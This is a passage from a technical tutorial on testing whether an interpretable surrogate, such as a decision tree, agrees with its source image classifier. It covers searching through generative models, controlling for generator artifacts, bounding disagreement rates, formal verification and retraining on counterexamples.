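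These figures also give a minimum for how often two of the classifiers disagree. If one classifier is right on 96% of images and another on 80%, they must disagree on at least 16%. For ConvNeXt-B and CLIP, this minimum was 96.42 − 80.01 = 16.41% on the original photographs. After the noise was added and removed, the minimum was 95.73 − 75.13 = 20.60%. The diffusion model therefore raised the minimum by about 4 percentage points without anyone searching for disagreement.

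A search can also be designed to increase the effect of image quality. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, trained a StyleGAN2 on handwritten digits, half of which they had blurred and made noisy. They ranked the generator's latent directions by how much each lowered a classifier's score for the correct digit. Of the top ten directions, three added noise, three hid part of the digit, one made it fainter and only three changed its shape.

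Along latent directions that add noise, a classifier trained on clean digits lost accuracy faster than one trained on corrupted digits. A search for disagreement between the two classifiers could therefore succeed just by adding noise. The generator learned this noise from its training data, so it isn't an artifact. But the disagreement matters little in practice if the system under test only receives clean digits.

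According to *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025), diffusion models also copy the frequency spectra of their training images closely on most measures, except in some of the finest detail. A tester should therefore check the generator's training images before attributing a strange texture to generator error.

### When agreement on generated images is misleading

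Because networks can tell generated images from real ones, two models can agree on the generated images and disagree on the real ones. Odunlami and colleagues trained a two-class network on generated images with the correct labels and real images with the labels swapped. In the most extreme case, the network had an error rate of 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. That network and an accurate classifier would agree on almost every generated image and disagree on almost every real one, so a search through that generator would be unlikely to reveal the disagreement.

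The researchers point out that ordinary training would almost never produce such a network. They also trained 90 networks of different designs on generated images alone. Networks with more errors on generated images usually had more errors on real ones too, and for one generator this relationship explained 92% of the variation. Results on generated images are a useful guide to results on real ones, but they don't give the actual error rate. The researchers compared the networks with true labels, not with each other, so we don't know whether disagreement between two models carries over to real images as well.

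### Images the generator rarely or never makes

A generator can also hide a disagreement by leaving out part of what real images show. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, measured such omissions in several early GANs. They used a network that labels every pixel with one of 336 kinds of object to compare 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences.

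They then looked for the generator's closest possible match to particular photographs. When a photograph showed a large human figure, the reconstruction often showed the scene without the person. The generator left objects out entirely instead of blurring or distorting them, so nobody looking only at the generated images would notice the omission.

Later GANs had smaller gaps. For bedrooms, a measure of the difference between the objects in real and generated images fell from 428.4 for WGAN-GP to 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. StyleGAN still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. These models are old, so the figures don't describe current generators. A tester can still use the same method on any generator whose images contain objects that a network can label.

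*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) explains why GANs are prone to omitting some kinds of image. Their training tends to penalize unrealistic images heavily and missing kinds of image only mildly. Maximum-likelihood training does the opposite, heavily penalizing a model that gives real images almost no probability. VAEs and diffusion models use objectives related to likelihood, so they should be less likely to omit a kind of image, but they may still produce it very rarely or badly. For example, *Beyond Real Data* (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced some classes better than others.

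A generator that produces a kind of image too rarely can be almost as bad as one that never produces it. Suppose 1% of a generator's random images show night scenes, and a tester runs 100 searches from random starting points. The chance that none starts from a night scene is about 37% (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If only 0.1% of the images show night scenes, the chance is about 90%. A search that starts in daylight might still reach a night scene, but the tester can't rely on that.

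Standard measures of a generator's variety can fail to show that it has stopped producing some kinds of image. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) simulated a digit generator that gradually stopped producing every digit but one. Recall, which estimates the share of real images that lie within the region covered by the generated ones, didn't change until the other digits had disappeared completely. FID got worse, but it is a single number for the whole set, so it doesn't show which digits are missing.

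Low recall can also be misleading. In *GenSyn10* it was only 0.263, which the paper attributes to smooth textures rather than missing kinds of object. It is more informative to sort real and generated images into the kinds that matter for the task, such as day and night, and compare how often each kind appears in the two sets.

### Parts shared with a model under test

The generator may share a component with one of the tested models. For example, Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder for the prompt, and a zero-shot CLIP classifier uses one for the class names. If both encoders represent "wooden spoon" much like "spoon on a wooden table", the generator will tend to draw an ordinary spoon on a table, and the classifier will accept it as a wooden spoon. Another classifier will reject it, so the search will overrepresent this disagreement.

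Augustin and colleagues used this combination in DiG-IN, although the classifier was a separately trained version of CLIP. They think the classifier's errors most likely come from how it encodes multi-word class names. They confirmed several of the errors on real images, so the shared design did not create those errors, but it may have made the search more likely to find errors of this kind than others.

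A model can also look too accurate when it shares a component with the generator that made its test images. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) tested classifiers built from diffusion models, which label an image by finding the description that best helps the model remove noise from it. Classifiers built from a version of Stable Diffusion did well on images generated by that version, but their accuracy dropped significantly on images from other versions. Some of the drop may reflect other weaknesses, but the paper attributes much of it to differences between the generators' images.

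The same problem arises if the surrogate's training images came from the generator that the tester later searches. The surrogate learned to match its source network on images with these traces, so it may agree with the network more often on them than on real images. The tester should use a different generator or at least compare the results with the surrogate's fidelity on real images.

### Changing only the starting noise

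Latent search can find changes that are not meaningful, even though every image comes from the generator. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) found a clear example in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*. They tried to make images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 pass as real to two networks that detect generated images, both trained on images from the same generator.

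The researchers used the prompt "photo of a" followed by one of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. They changed only the starting noise, following the detector's gradient. They stopped when the detector rated the image as more likely real than generated, or after 100 steps.

For every prompt, the search found six images that passed as real, often within about 10 steps. It was rerun with new starting noise until there were six, so not every attempt necessarily succeeded. In a separate test on 100 class names, 75% of the attempts against one detector succeeded.

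The successful images looked no less realistic than the originals and matched their prompts equally well, as measured by the average CLIP score (28.05 before the search and 28.18 after it). The changed noise vectors didn't form a separate group when the researchers plotted them alongside the originals, so a check that only rejects unusual latent vectors would probably have accepted them.

The search therefore reversed the detectors' outputs without changing what the images showed. The same could happen in a surrogate test. If the surrogate reacts to a faint pattern and its source network doesn't, a search can strengthen the pattern until the two models assign different labels. People will accept the image as valid, and a tester may wrongly attribute the disagreement to something visible in it.

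The effect is probably stronger for these detectors than for object classifiers, since they have to rely on faint traces in generated images. When Stutz and colleagues searched for errors in digit and clothing classifiers, the changes they found mostly made sense to a viewer. Retraining can also reduce weaknesses like those of the detectors. After Zhou and colleagues retrained their detector on 6,000 of the images they had found, only 25% of attempts succeeded, and its average accuracy across eight generators rose from 79.2% to 94.6%.

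A tester can check whether a faint pattern caused a disagreement by saving the first and last images of each search and comparing them. If the models agreed on the first and disagree on the last, but people can't see any relevant difference between the two, the visible content probably isn't the cause. The models still disagree on the last image, but the tester should describe this as sensitivity to a faint pattern rather than a disagreement about, say, koalas.

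### Five controls

No single control separates all these causes. For each control, the table shows what a reassuring result makes unlikely and what could still be wrong.

| Control | Reassuring result | What it makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples from the generator | Disagreement is about as rare as on real images | The generator's ordinary images separate the models | The search may reach artifacts that random samples rarely contain |
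| Real images before and after reconstruction | Disagreement hardly changes | The reconstruction process itself separates the models | Other parts of the generator may add artifacts |
| Mild blur or recompression | The counterexample still divides the models | The disagreement depends on very fine detail | The generator may have made a larger error, such as a misshapen object |
| A generator of another type | The same kind of image divides the models | The cause is a trace specific to one generator | Both generators may share a trace or a coverage gap |
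| Matching real images | The models disagree on these too | The disagreement occurs only on generated images | Such images may be very rare in use |

The reconstruction control is easiest with a VAE, which can encode and decode a real image. With Stable Diffusion, the tester can do the same with its autoencoder, as Rajan and colleagues did. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that such reconstructions have similar frequency patterns to fully generated images, so they are a reasonable substitute. But Mandelli and colleagues saw fewer traces in reconstructed images than in fully generated ones, so this control may underestimate the effect. To include the denoising steps, the tester can add some noise to the encoded image and use the diffusion model to remove it.

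For a GAN, the tester must search for a latent vector that reproduces each real image. Bau and colleagues found that this search fails for large GANs, so they reconstructed images from the generator's later layers instead. If the later layers can't produce an image, the whole generator can't either. But the later layers can produce images that the whole generator can't, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that latent search could find the image. A poor reconstruction may also be due to the reconstruction method rather than the generator.

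Blur removes many generator traces, but it also removes real detail, such as fur or a hairline crack, and the two models may respond differently to the blur itself. As a control, the tester should blur real images by the same amount and measure how much disagreement changes on them. Recompression has a similar drawback. Mandelli and colleagues note that JPEG compression can hide generator traces but adds its own pattern in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.

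The second generator should differ from the first in design. *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (2026) found that the traces of ProGAN, a GAN, and Stable Diffusion lie at mostly different frequencies. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 99.3% accurate on images from that model and 99.0% on those from version 1.5. On a set with images from BigGAN, its accuracy was 49.6%, no better than guessing. Version 1.5 would therefore be a poor second generator for a search that used version 1.4, and BigGAN would be much better.

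Even very different generators can leave some of the same traces in their images. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a small rise at the highest frequencies in images from many kinds of generator. Two generators trained on the same photographs may also fail to produce the same kinds of image.

Testing the two models on matching real images avoids generator traces. The tester should describe each counterexample in words, collect real images that fit the description, and only then run the models. Choosing images after seeing the models' outputs would make it too easy to confirm the expected result. If no match turns up, the cause of the disagreement remains unknown, because the generated image may be an artifact or may show something real but rare.

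### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester compares a surrogate with its source network and gets the following results. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Images | Share on which the models disagree |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real images | 4% |
| The generator's reconstructions of those images | 9% |
| 1,000 random samples from the generator | 12% |
| The final images of 1,000 searches | 60% |

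The surrogate and its source network disagree on 4% of the real images and 9% of their reconstructions. The two sets should show the same things, so reconstruction itself adds 5 percentage points of disagreement. The cause could be blur, a decoder trace or a missing object. The tester could blur the real images slightly to see whether that alone adds a similar amount.

The 5 points are also a net change. Perhaps 60 images gained a disagreement when the generator reconstructed them and 10 lost one:

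40 + 60 − 10 = 90 disagreements

The generator creates disagreement in the 60 cases and erases real disagreement in the 10. The 10 are just as important, because a search through the generator may miss others like them. With these counts, the 95% interval for the net change is about 3.4 to 6.6 points, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

**From 9% to 12%.** The random samples show different things from the real images, so these 3 points may come from extra artifacts, invalid images or a different mix of content. The mix alone could explain them. Suppose the models disagree on 5% of daylight scenes and 25% of night scenes, and that 20% of the reconstructions but 35% of the random samples show night:

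- Reconstructions: 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 25% = 9%
- Random samples: 0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 25% = 12%

In this case, the generator produces too many night scenes but adds no further artifacts. The tester can check this by comparing the disagreement rates for day and night separately.

The rise in disagreement from 12% on the reconstructions to 60% after the search measures how well the search finds disagreements. It doesn't mean that the models disagree on 60% of any natural set of images, and a longer search might raise the figure to 90% without any change in the models. The tester also can't subtract 12 from 60 and call the remaining 48 percentage points real disagreement. The search may find rare but realistic images, or it may strengthen the artifacts that caused some of the disagreements on the reconstructions.

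To find out whether the disagreements are real or come from the generator's errors, the tester could draw 50 of the 600 counterexamples at random and look for matching real images. Suppose 40 have a match, and the models disagree on 12 of those matches. That is 30%, compared with 4% for real images in general, a rate that would give one or two disagreements in 40. The search has therefore found kinds of real image on which the surrogate is unusually unreliable.

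The other 28 matches are harder to interpret because the original disagreements may have depended on artifacts, or the real images may lack whatever detail made the models disagree. The 10 counterexamples without a match remain unexplained, so the tester should report them separately instead of counting them as real or false.

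## Judging and repairing the surrogate

A counterexample that passes the checks for generator error shows that the surrogate fails on at least one realistic input. It doesn't show how often the surrogate fails, because the search was looking for failures. To estimate that, the tester has to run both models on randomly drawn inputs. The tester can use counterexamples to find the kinds of input on which the surrogate is unreliable, and to retrain it. Retraining may only move the failures to other inputs, so the retrained surrogate needs testing on new ones.

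### What a counterexample establishes

One counterexample refutes the claim that the surrogate matches its source network on every realistic input, but the two could disagree on one realistic input in ten or one in ten million. The number of counterexamples found doesn't measure this rate, because a longer search usually finds more of them for the same two models.

The disagreement also has to be reproducible from an ordinary image file. A generator outputs pixel values with many decimal places, and saving the image in such a file rounds each value to one of 256 levels. If the models disagree only before the rounding, a user can't reproduce the disagreement by submitting the saved file.

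Small differences between computers can matter too. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that, to account for this, the contest's organizers reran every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment. They put counterexamples that met the required output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate class. A tester could likewise make a separate list of images on which one model's top two classes are almost tied.

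### Estimating a rate

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 latent vectors at random from the distribution used to train the generator, and the two models agree on all 3,000 images. If the true disagreement rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If the surrogate and its source network agree on all 3,000 images, their disagreement rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. When there are no disagreements, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of images. If the models disagree on 12 of the 3,000 images, the estimated rate is 0.4%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.7%.

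The calculation counts every generated image, including invalid ones. If raters accept 90% of a sample, about 2,700 of the 3,000 images are valid, and the bound for valid images rises to about 0.11%.

The bound also holds only for the generator's mix of images. Suppose the models disagree on 0.2% of daylight scenes and 6% of night scenes. If 1% of the generator's images show night, the overall rate is about 0.26%. If 20% of the inputs in actual use show night, the rate there is 1.36%, about five times as high. The tester can correct for this by estimating a rate for each kind of scene and weighting it by how common that kind is in use, provided the generated night scenes resemble real ones. A random sample of real inputs from the deployed system is better, and nobody has to label them.

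Random sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If the models disagree on one generated image in a million, 3,000 random images have about a 0.3% chance of including a disagreement. A search guided by the disagreement score might find one in minutes.

### When a search finds nothing

Failing to find a disagreement is much weaker evidence about the surrogate than finding one. Each search may have stopped at a local optimum or run out of budget, and no search can reach a kind of image the generator never produces.

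Suppose 100 searches from random starting points all fail. The same shortcut gives 3/100, so with 95% confidence a single such search succeeds less than about 3% of the time. This limit on the success rate gives little information about how many counterexamples exist. If only one starting point in 500 leads to a counterexample, 100 searches will all fail about 82% of the time.

The tester can measure how sensitive the search is by planting a failure. If the surrogate is a decision tree, for example, the tester could change the label of one leaf that covers 0.1% of images and run the search again. If the search misses the planted failure, then finding nothing earlier was weak evidence that the surrogate and source agree. Finding the planted failure is encouraging, but real failures may be harder to reach.

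### Proving agreement through a generator

A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. For a surrogate, the region could be a set Z of latent vectors, and the property could be

|f(G(z)) − g(G(z))| ≤ ε for every z in Z

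The software treats the generator and both models as one network that takes z as input. It computes bounds on the output over the whole region. If these are too loose to settle the question, it splits the region into smaller parts and computes bounds for each. When it finishes, it has either a proof or a counterexample, so local optima are not a concern. In practice, it often runs out of time or memory first.

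Katz, Corso and colleagues used this approach on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images (*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, 2021). Their generator took the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two latent numbers, and produced grayscale images of 8 × 16 pixels. Most verification tools could not handle the design of their original, larger generator, so they trained a simpler one, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate it.

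They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could output for any generated image. This proved that an aircraft starting within the runway's limits and with a reasonably small heading error would stay on the runway. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so splitting each of 100 latent numbers into two parts would give about 10^30 cells.

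The proof covers only images that the generator can make. Katz and colleagues had also excluded the edges of the latent space, where the generator often produced artifacts, by limiting both latent numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 1, which leaves 64% of the original latent square. To see what the generator missed, they used verification software to find the closest image it could make to each training image. Another simple generator, trained as a GAN, seemed to draw only the stretches of runway between the centerline dashes, so a proof using it would not have covered images that show the dashes.

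Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, verified much larger networks by shrinking the region to a line. Their decoder had 74,128 neurons and their classifier had 24,676. The classifier detects 40 attributes, such as baldness, in photographs of faces. They encoded a face and its mirror image and took the straight line between the two latent vectors, along which the decoded head appears to turn. They proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same at every point on the line.

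The decoder maps even a straight line in latent space to a complicated curve in image space. Common verification methods enclose this curve in a simpler convex shape, which also contains nonsensical images such as the pixel-by-pixel average of two faces. In experiments by Mirman and colleagues, these methods could not prove anything useful. They instead tracked the curve as a chain of short segments and replaced some of them with boxes to save memory.

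This method can also bound a rate with certainty. On a line that adds a mustache to a face, the classifier's "no beard" answer was correct for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. Random sampling would need roughly 2.3 billion images to give such a narrow interval at 99.99% confidence. The same method could bound the share of a path between two real images where two networks disagree. But a line is only a tiny part of a latent space with 32 or 64 dimensions.

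Later work has used somewhat larger inputs. The generator in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) takes one condition and four latent numbers and produces 32 × 32 pixel images. A benchmark in the 2026 contest also uses one condition and four latent numbers, each limited to a small range. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) joins a decoder to a controller and verifies convex regions of the latent space. All of these inputs are far smaller than Stable Diffusion's 16,384 latent numbers.

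Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding whether two networks with ReLU units (a common, piecewise linear kind) give the same top label throughout a region is coNP-complete, so no known method does this efficiently in all cases. Their tool tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer, which helps prove that the outputs are numerically close, but not that the top labels match. They therefore propose a weaker property that takes the networks' confidence into account, and their tool proved this property in more than four times as many cases as α,β-CROWN, a general verifier. The approach works best for networks with similar weights, such as a network and its pruned copy. A decision-tree surrogate has no layers to compare.

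A tree could make verification easier in another way, because each leaf gives one label to a whole region. The software only has to prove that the source network gives the same label throughout that region. If the tree splits on individual latent coordinates, each leaf is a box in latent space, which is a standard region for verification tools.

### Which pairs researchers have tested

Most published studies compare two ordinary classifiers, or a student and its teacher, rather than an interpretable surrogate and its source network. DiffGAN and DiG-IN compared pairs of classifiers, DFlare compared classifiers with their compressed versions, and ConfiG compared a teacher with its student. Katz and colleagues and Mirman and colleagues each verified a single model whose inputs came from a generator.

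The results for these pairs are only a rough guide to what a tester will find with a decision tree. A small tree probably disagrees with its source network more often than a good student does, so counterexamples should be easier to find. But an ordinary test set might also reveal many of these failures.

ABELE, a method that Guidotti and colleagues published in 2019, is closer to the case at hand. To explain a classifier's label for one image, ABELE encodes the image with an autoencoder, creates similar latent vectors, decodes them and records the classifier's labels for the decoded images. It then fits a decision tree to the latent vectors and labels. The tree is a readable surrogate meant to hold only near the original image, so a counterexample far from that image isn't evidence against it.

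The tree was trained on the decoder's images, so searching through the same decoder does not test the tree independently. A tester should also take real images similar to the original, encode them and compare the tree's labels with the classifier's. Any disagreement could come from the tree or from details that the encoder loses, and either is a failure for someone relying on the explanation.

### Turning counterexamples into a stated limit

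The tester has to find out what the counterexample images have in common and turn that into a limit that users can apply, because users can't tell from a folder of 300 images alone when to distrust the surrogate.

The tester can tag each image with visible properties, such as the time of day, and with the labels from both models. If the surrogate is a decision tree, the tester can also record which leaf each image reached. If 70 of 120 night-time counterexamples reached the same leaf, one of the conditions leading to that leaf probably works badly at night.

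A property that many counterexamples share isn't necessarily the cause of the failures. If 40% of the counterexamples are night scenes, but 40% of the search's starting images are too, night may have nothing to do with the failures. Someone who tries enough tags will also find patterns by chance. The tester should treat each group as a guess and check it on real images that weren't used to form it.

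Suppose a tester collects 400 new real photographs of traffic signs at night, and the models disagree on 60 of them. The disagreement rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 11.5% to 18.5%. If the rate in daylight is 2%, the tester could recommend the tree for understanding the network's decisions on daylight photographs and warn users to expect a different label from the tree for roughly one sign in seven at night. Users can apply this limit because they can tell day from night without running either model. A limit such as "unreliable on images near the network's decision boundary" would be much harder to use.

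### Retraining on counterexamples

The simplest repair is to add counterexamples, labeled by the source network, to the surrogate's training data, then refit the surrogate and repeat the search. The tester should set aside some counterexamples from each group to check the result. The training set should keep the original data, and counterexamples should not dominate it, since Jalal and colleagues found that a classifier trained on too many generated pairs could overfit to artifacts.

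Refitting a decision tree can change its first split and therefore its predictions everywhere. The tester can instead replace the failing leaf with a small subtree. Only inputs that reach that leaf can get a different label, so the repair can't cause failures in the rest of the tree. But every new split makes the tree a little harder to read, and after enough repairs it may be too hard to read to serve its purpose.

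### Training the generator to find disagreements

Data-free adversarial distillation makes this cycle of search and repair part of training itself. Engineers use it to train a student when they have the teacher but not its training data. Unlike latent search, it draws the latent vectors at random and changes the generator's weights. The method of Fang and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with a fixed teacher, an untrained student and an untrained generator.
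2. Generate a batch of images from random latent vectors and run both models on them.
3. Update the student to reduce the average absolute difference between the two models' outputs. Repeat this and the previous step five times.
4. Generate another batch and update the generator to increase the same difference.
5. Return to step 2.

The absolute difference works better here than the squared difference or KL divergence, because the gradients of those two measures shrink toward zero as the student approaches the teacher, and the generator stops learning. The method also discourages the generator from repeating one image, because the student soon learns to match the teacher on it.

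This procedure does not require realistic images. Fang and colleagues used it to train good students with images that people could not recognize. The table gives percent accuracy on real test images. Each student used roughly half as much computation as its teacher, or less.

| Student's training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's original data | 98.8 | 93.9 | 73.3 |
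| Similar real images | 96.0 | 91.2 | 69.0 |
| Unrelated real images | 95.7 | 44.5 | 13.3 |
| Random noise | 74.7 | 10.1 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial generator | 98.3 | 93.3 | 67.7 |
| *(Teacher's own accuracy)* | *98.9* | *95.5* | *77.5* |

On CIFAR-10, training the student on unrecognizable images worked almost as well as training it on the original data, while real photographs of street scenes worked badly. An image can therefore be useful for training even if it would be worthless as a counterexample about ordinary inputs. Searching for disagreement between the student and the source network clearly helped, since a student trained on random noise was about as accurate as guessing.

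These accuracies only loosely limit how often student and teacher agree. With accuracies of 93.3% and 95.5% on CIFAR-10, the two could agree on 88.8% to 97.8% of test images. On CIFAR-100, they must disagree on at least 9.8% of test images.

Micaelli and Storkey (2019) developed a similar method that needs no real data. It uses KL divergence and also trains the student to match where the teacher's layers respond most strongly. In a later comparison on CIFAR-100, their student reached 67.7% accuracy, about 10 points below its teacher.

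Qu, Wang and Xiao (2021), in *Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation*, raised the CIFAR-100 figure to 77.05%, using a stronger teacher that scored 81.13%. They call this a 13.8% improvement on Fang and colleagues, but the difference is 9.35 percentage points. One of their changes is poorly suited to training a surrogate. They blend two generated images and train the student to output the same blend of the teacher's two outputs. The teacher's output on the blended image may be different, so this can improve the student's accuracy while training it to disagree with the teacher.

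Shao, Zhang and Wang, in *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025; first published in a journal in 2023), give the generator a class label as well as a random vector. They argue that generators without labels tend to neglect some classes and produce ambiguous images. They also describe making the images more realistic without real data by matching the feature averages and variances that many teachers store from training.

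These methods are of little use to a tester who has real data and whose surrogate is a small decision tree. The generator's updates need gradients from both models, which a decision tree doesn't provide, and the tree would use up splits on images that nobody will submit. The methods make more sense when the original data are confidential and the surrogate is a network.

### Forgetting earlier repairs

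As the generator changes, a student can stop matching the teacher on images from earlier rounds. *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* (Patel, Mopuri and Qiu, 2023) studies this forgetting. Storing some old images and continuing to train on them doesn't always prevent it. On images of house numbers, one method that did this reached 94.11% accuracy at its best but averaged 81.67% over the last fifth of training. The same basic method without stored images averaged 95.72%.

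Patel and colleagues' own method first tries an update on the new images and checks how well the student would then do on the old ones. It then chooses the actual update to improve both results. On house numbers, it averaged 95.59% at the end of training with stored images. With a VAE that recreates earlier images, it averaged 95.91%, barely better than with no replay. The VAE helped more on Tiny ImageNet, raising the average from 44.38% without replay to 48.48%.

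A tester with held-out real images can also measure fidelity after every round and keep the best version. Without them, the tester can't tell whether training stopped at a bad moment. A decision tree fitted from scratch to the data from all rounds doesn't forget old cases in this way, although a tree of limited size may still lose accuracy on them when it is fitted to new ones as well.

### Whether retraining removes failures or moves them

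After retraining, the surrogate will probably agree with its source network on most of the counterexamples it learned from. That alone is no evidence of a repair, because the surrogate may have memorized them. The tester needs to compare disagreement before and after retraining on several sets of images:

| Images | Failures removed | Failures memorized | Failures moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples used for retraining | Falls | Falls | Falls |
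| Held-back counterexamples of the same kinds | Falls | Hardly changes | Falls |
| New real images of those kinds | Falls | Hardly changes | Falls |
| Real images of other kinds | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Rises |

A new search is also worthwhile, but the number of counterexamples it finds is a poor measure of improvement because it depends on the search budget. The kinds of images it finds are more informative.

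The overall disagreement rate can fall even when retraining creates new disagreements. Suppose disagreements on 1,000 real images fall from 40 to 35 because retraining fixed 15 and created 10. If retraining were equally likely to fix a disagreement or create one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time. The tester therefore has little evidence that the surrogate improved, and users face 10 new failures.

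Retraining on counterexamples may not fix all of them. In experiments by Stanton and colleagues, one student matched its teacher on only 95% of the student's own training images. At that rate, retraining on 1,000 counterexamples would leave about 50 of them unfixed, not counting any failures on new images.

Stanton and colleagues blamed optimization for the mismatch between student and teacher networks, so a different training procedure might help a student network more than additional counterexamples. A small decision tree, however, may be unable to represent the network's behavior. If its number of leaves is fixed, adding a split for night scenes means removing one that handled something else. When failures keep moving from one kind of image to another, the tester has to accept a larger tree or state a narrower limit on its use.
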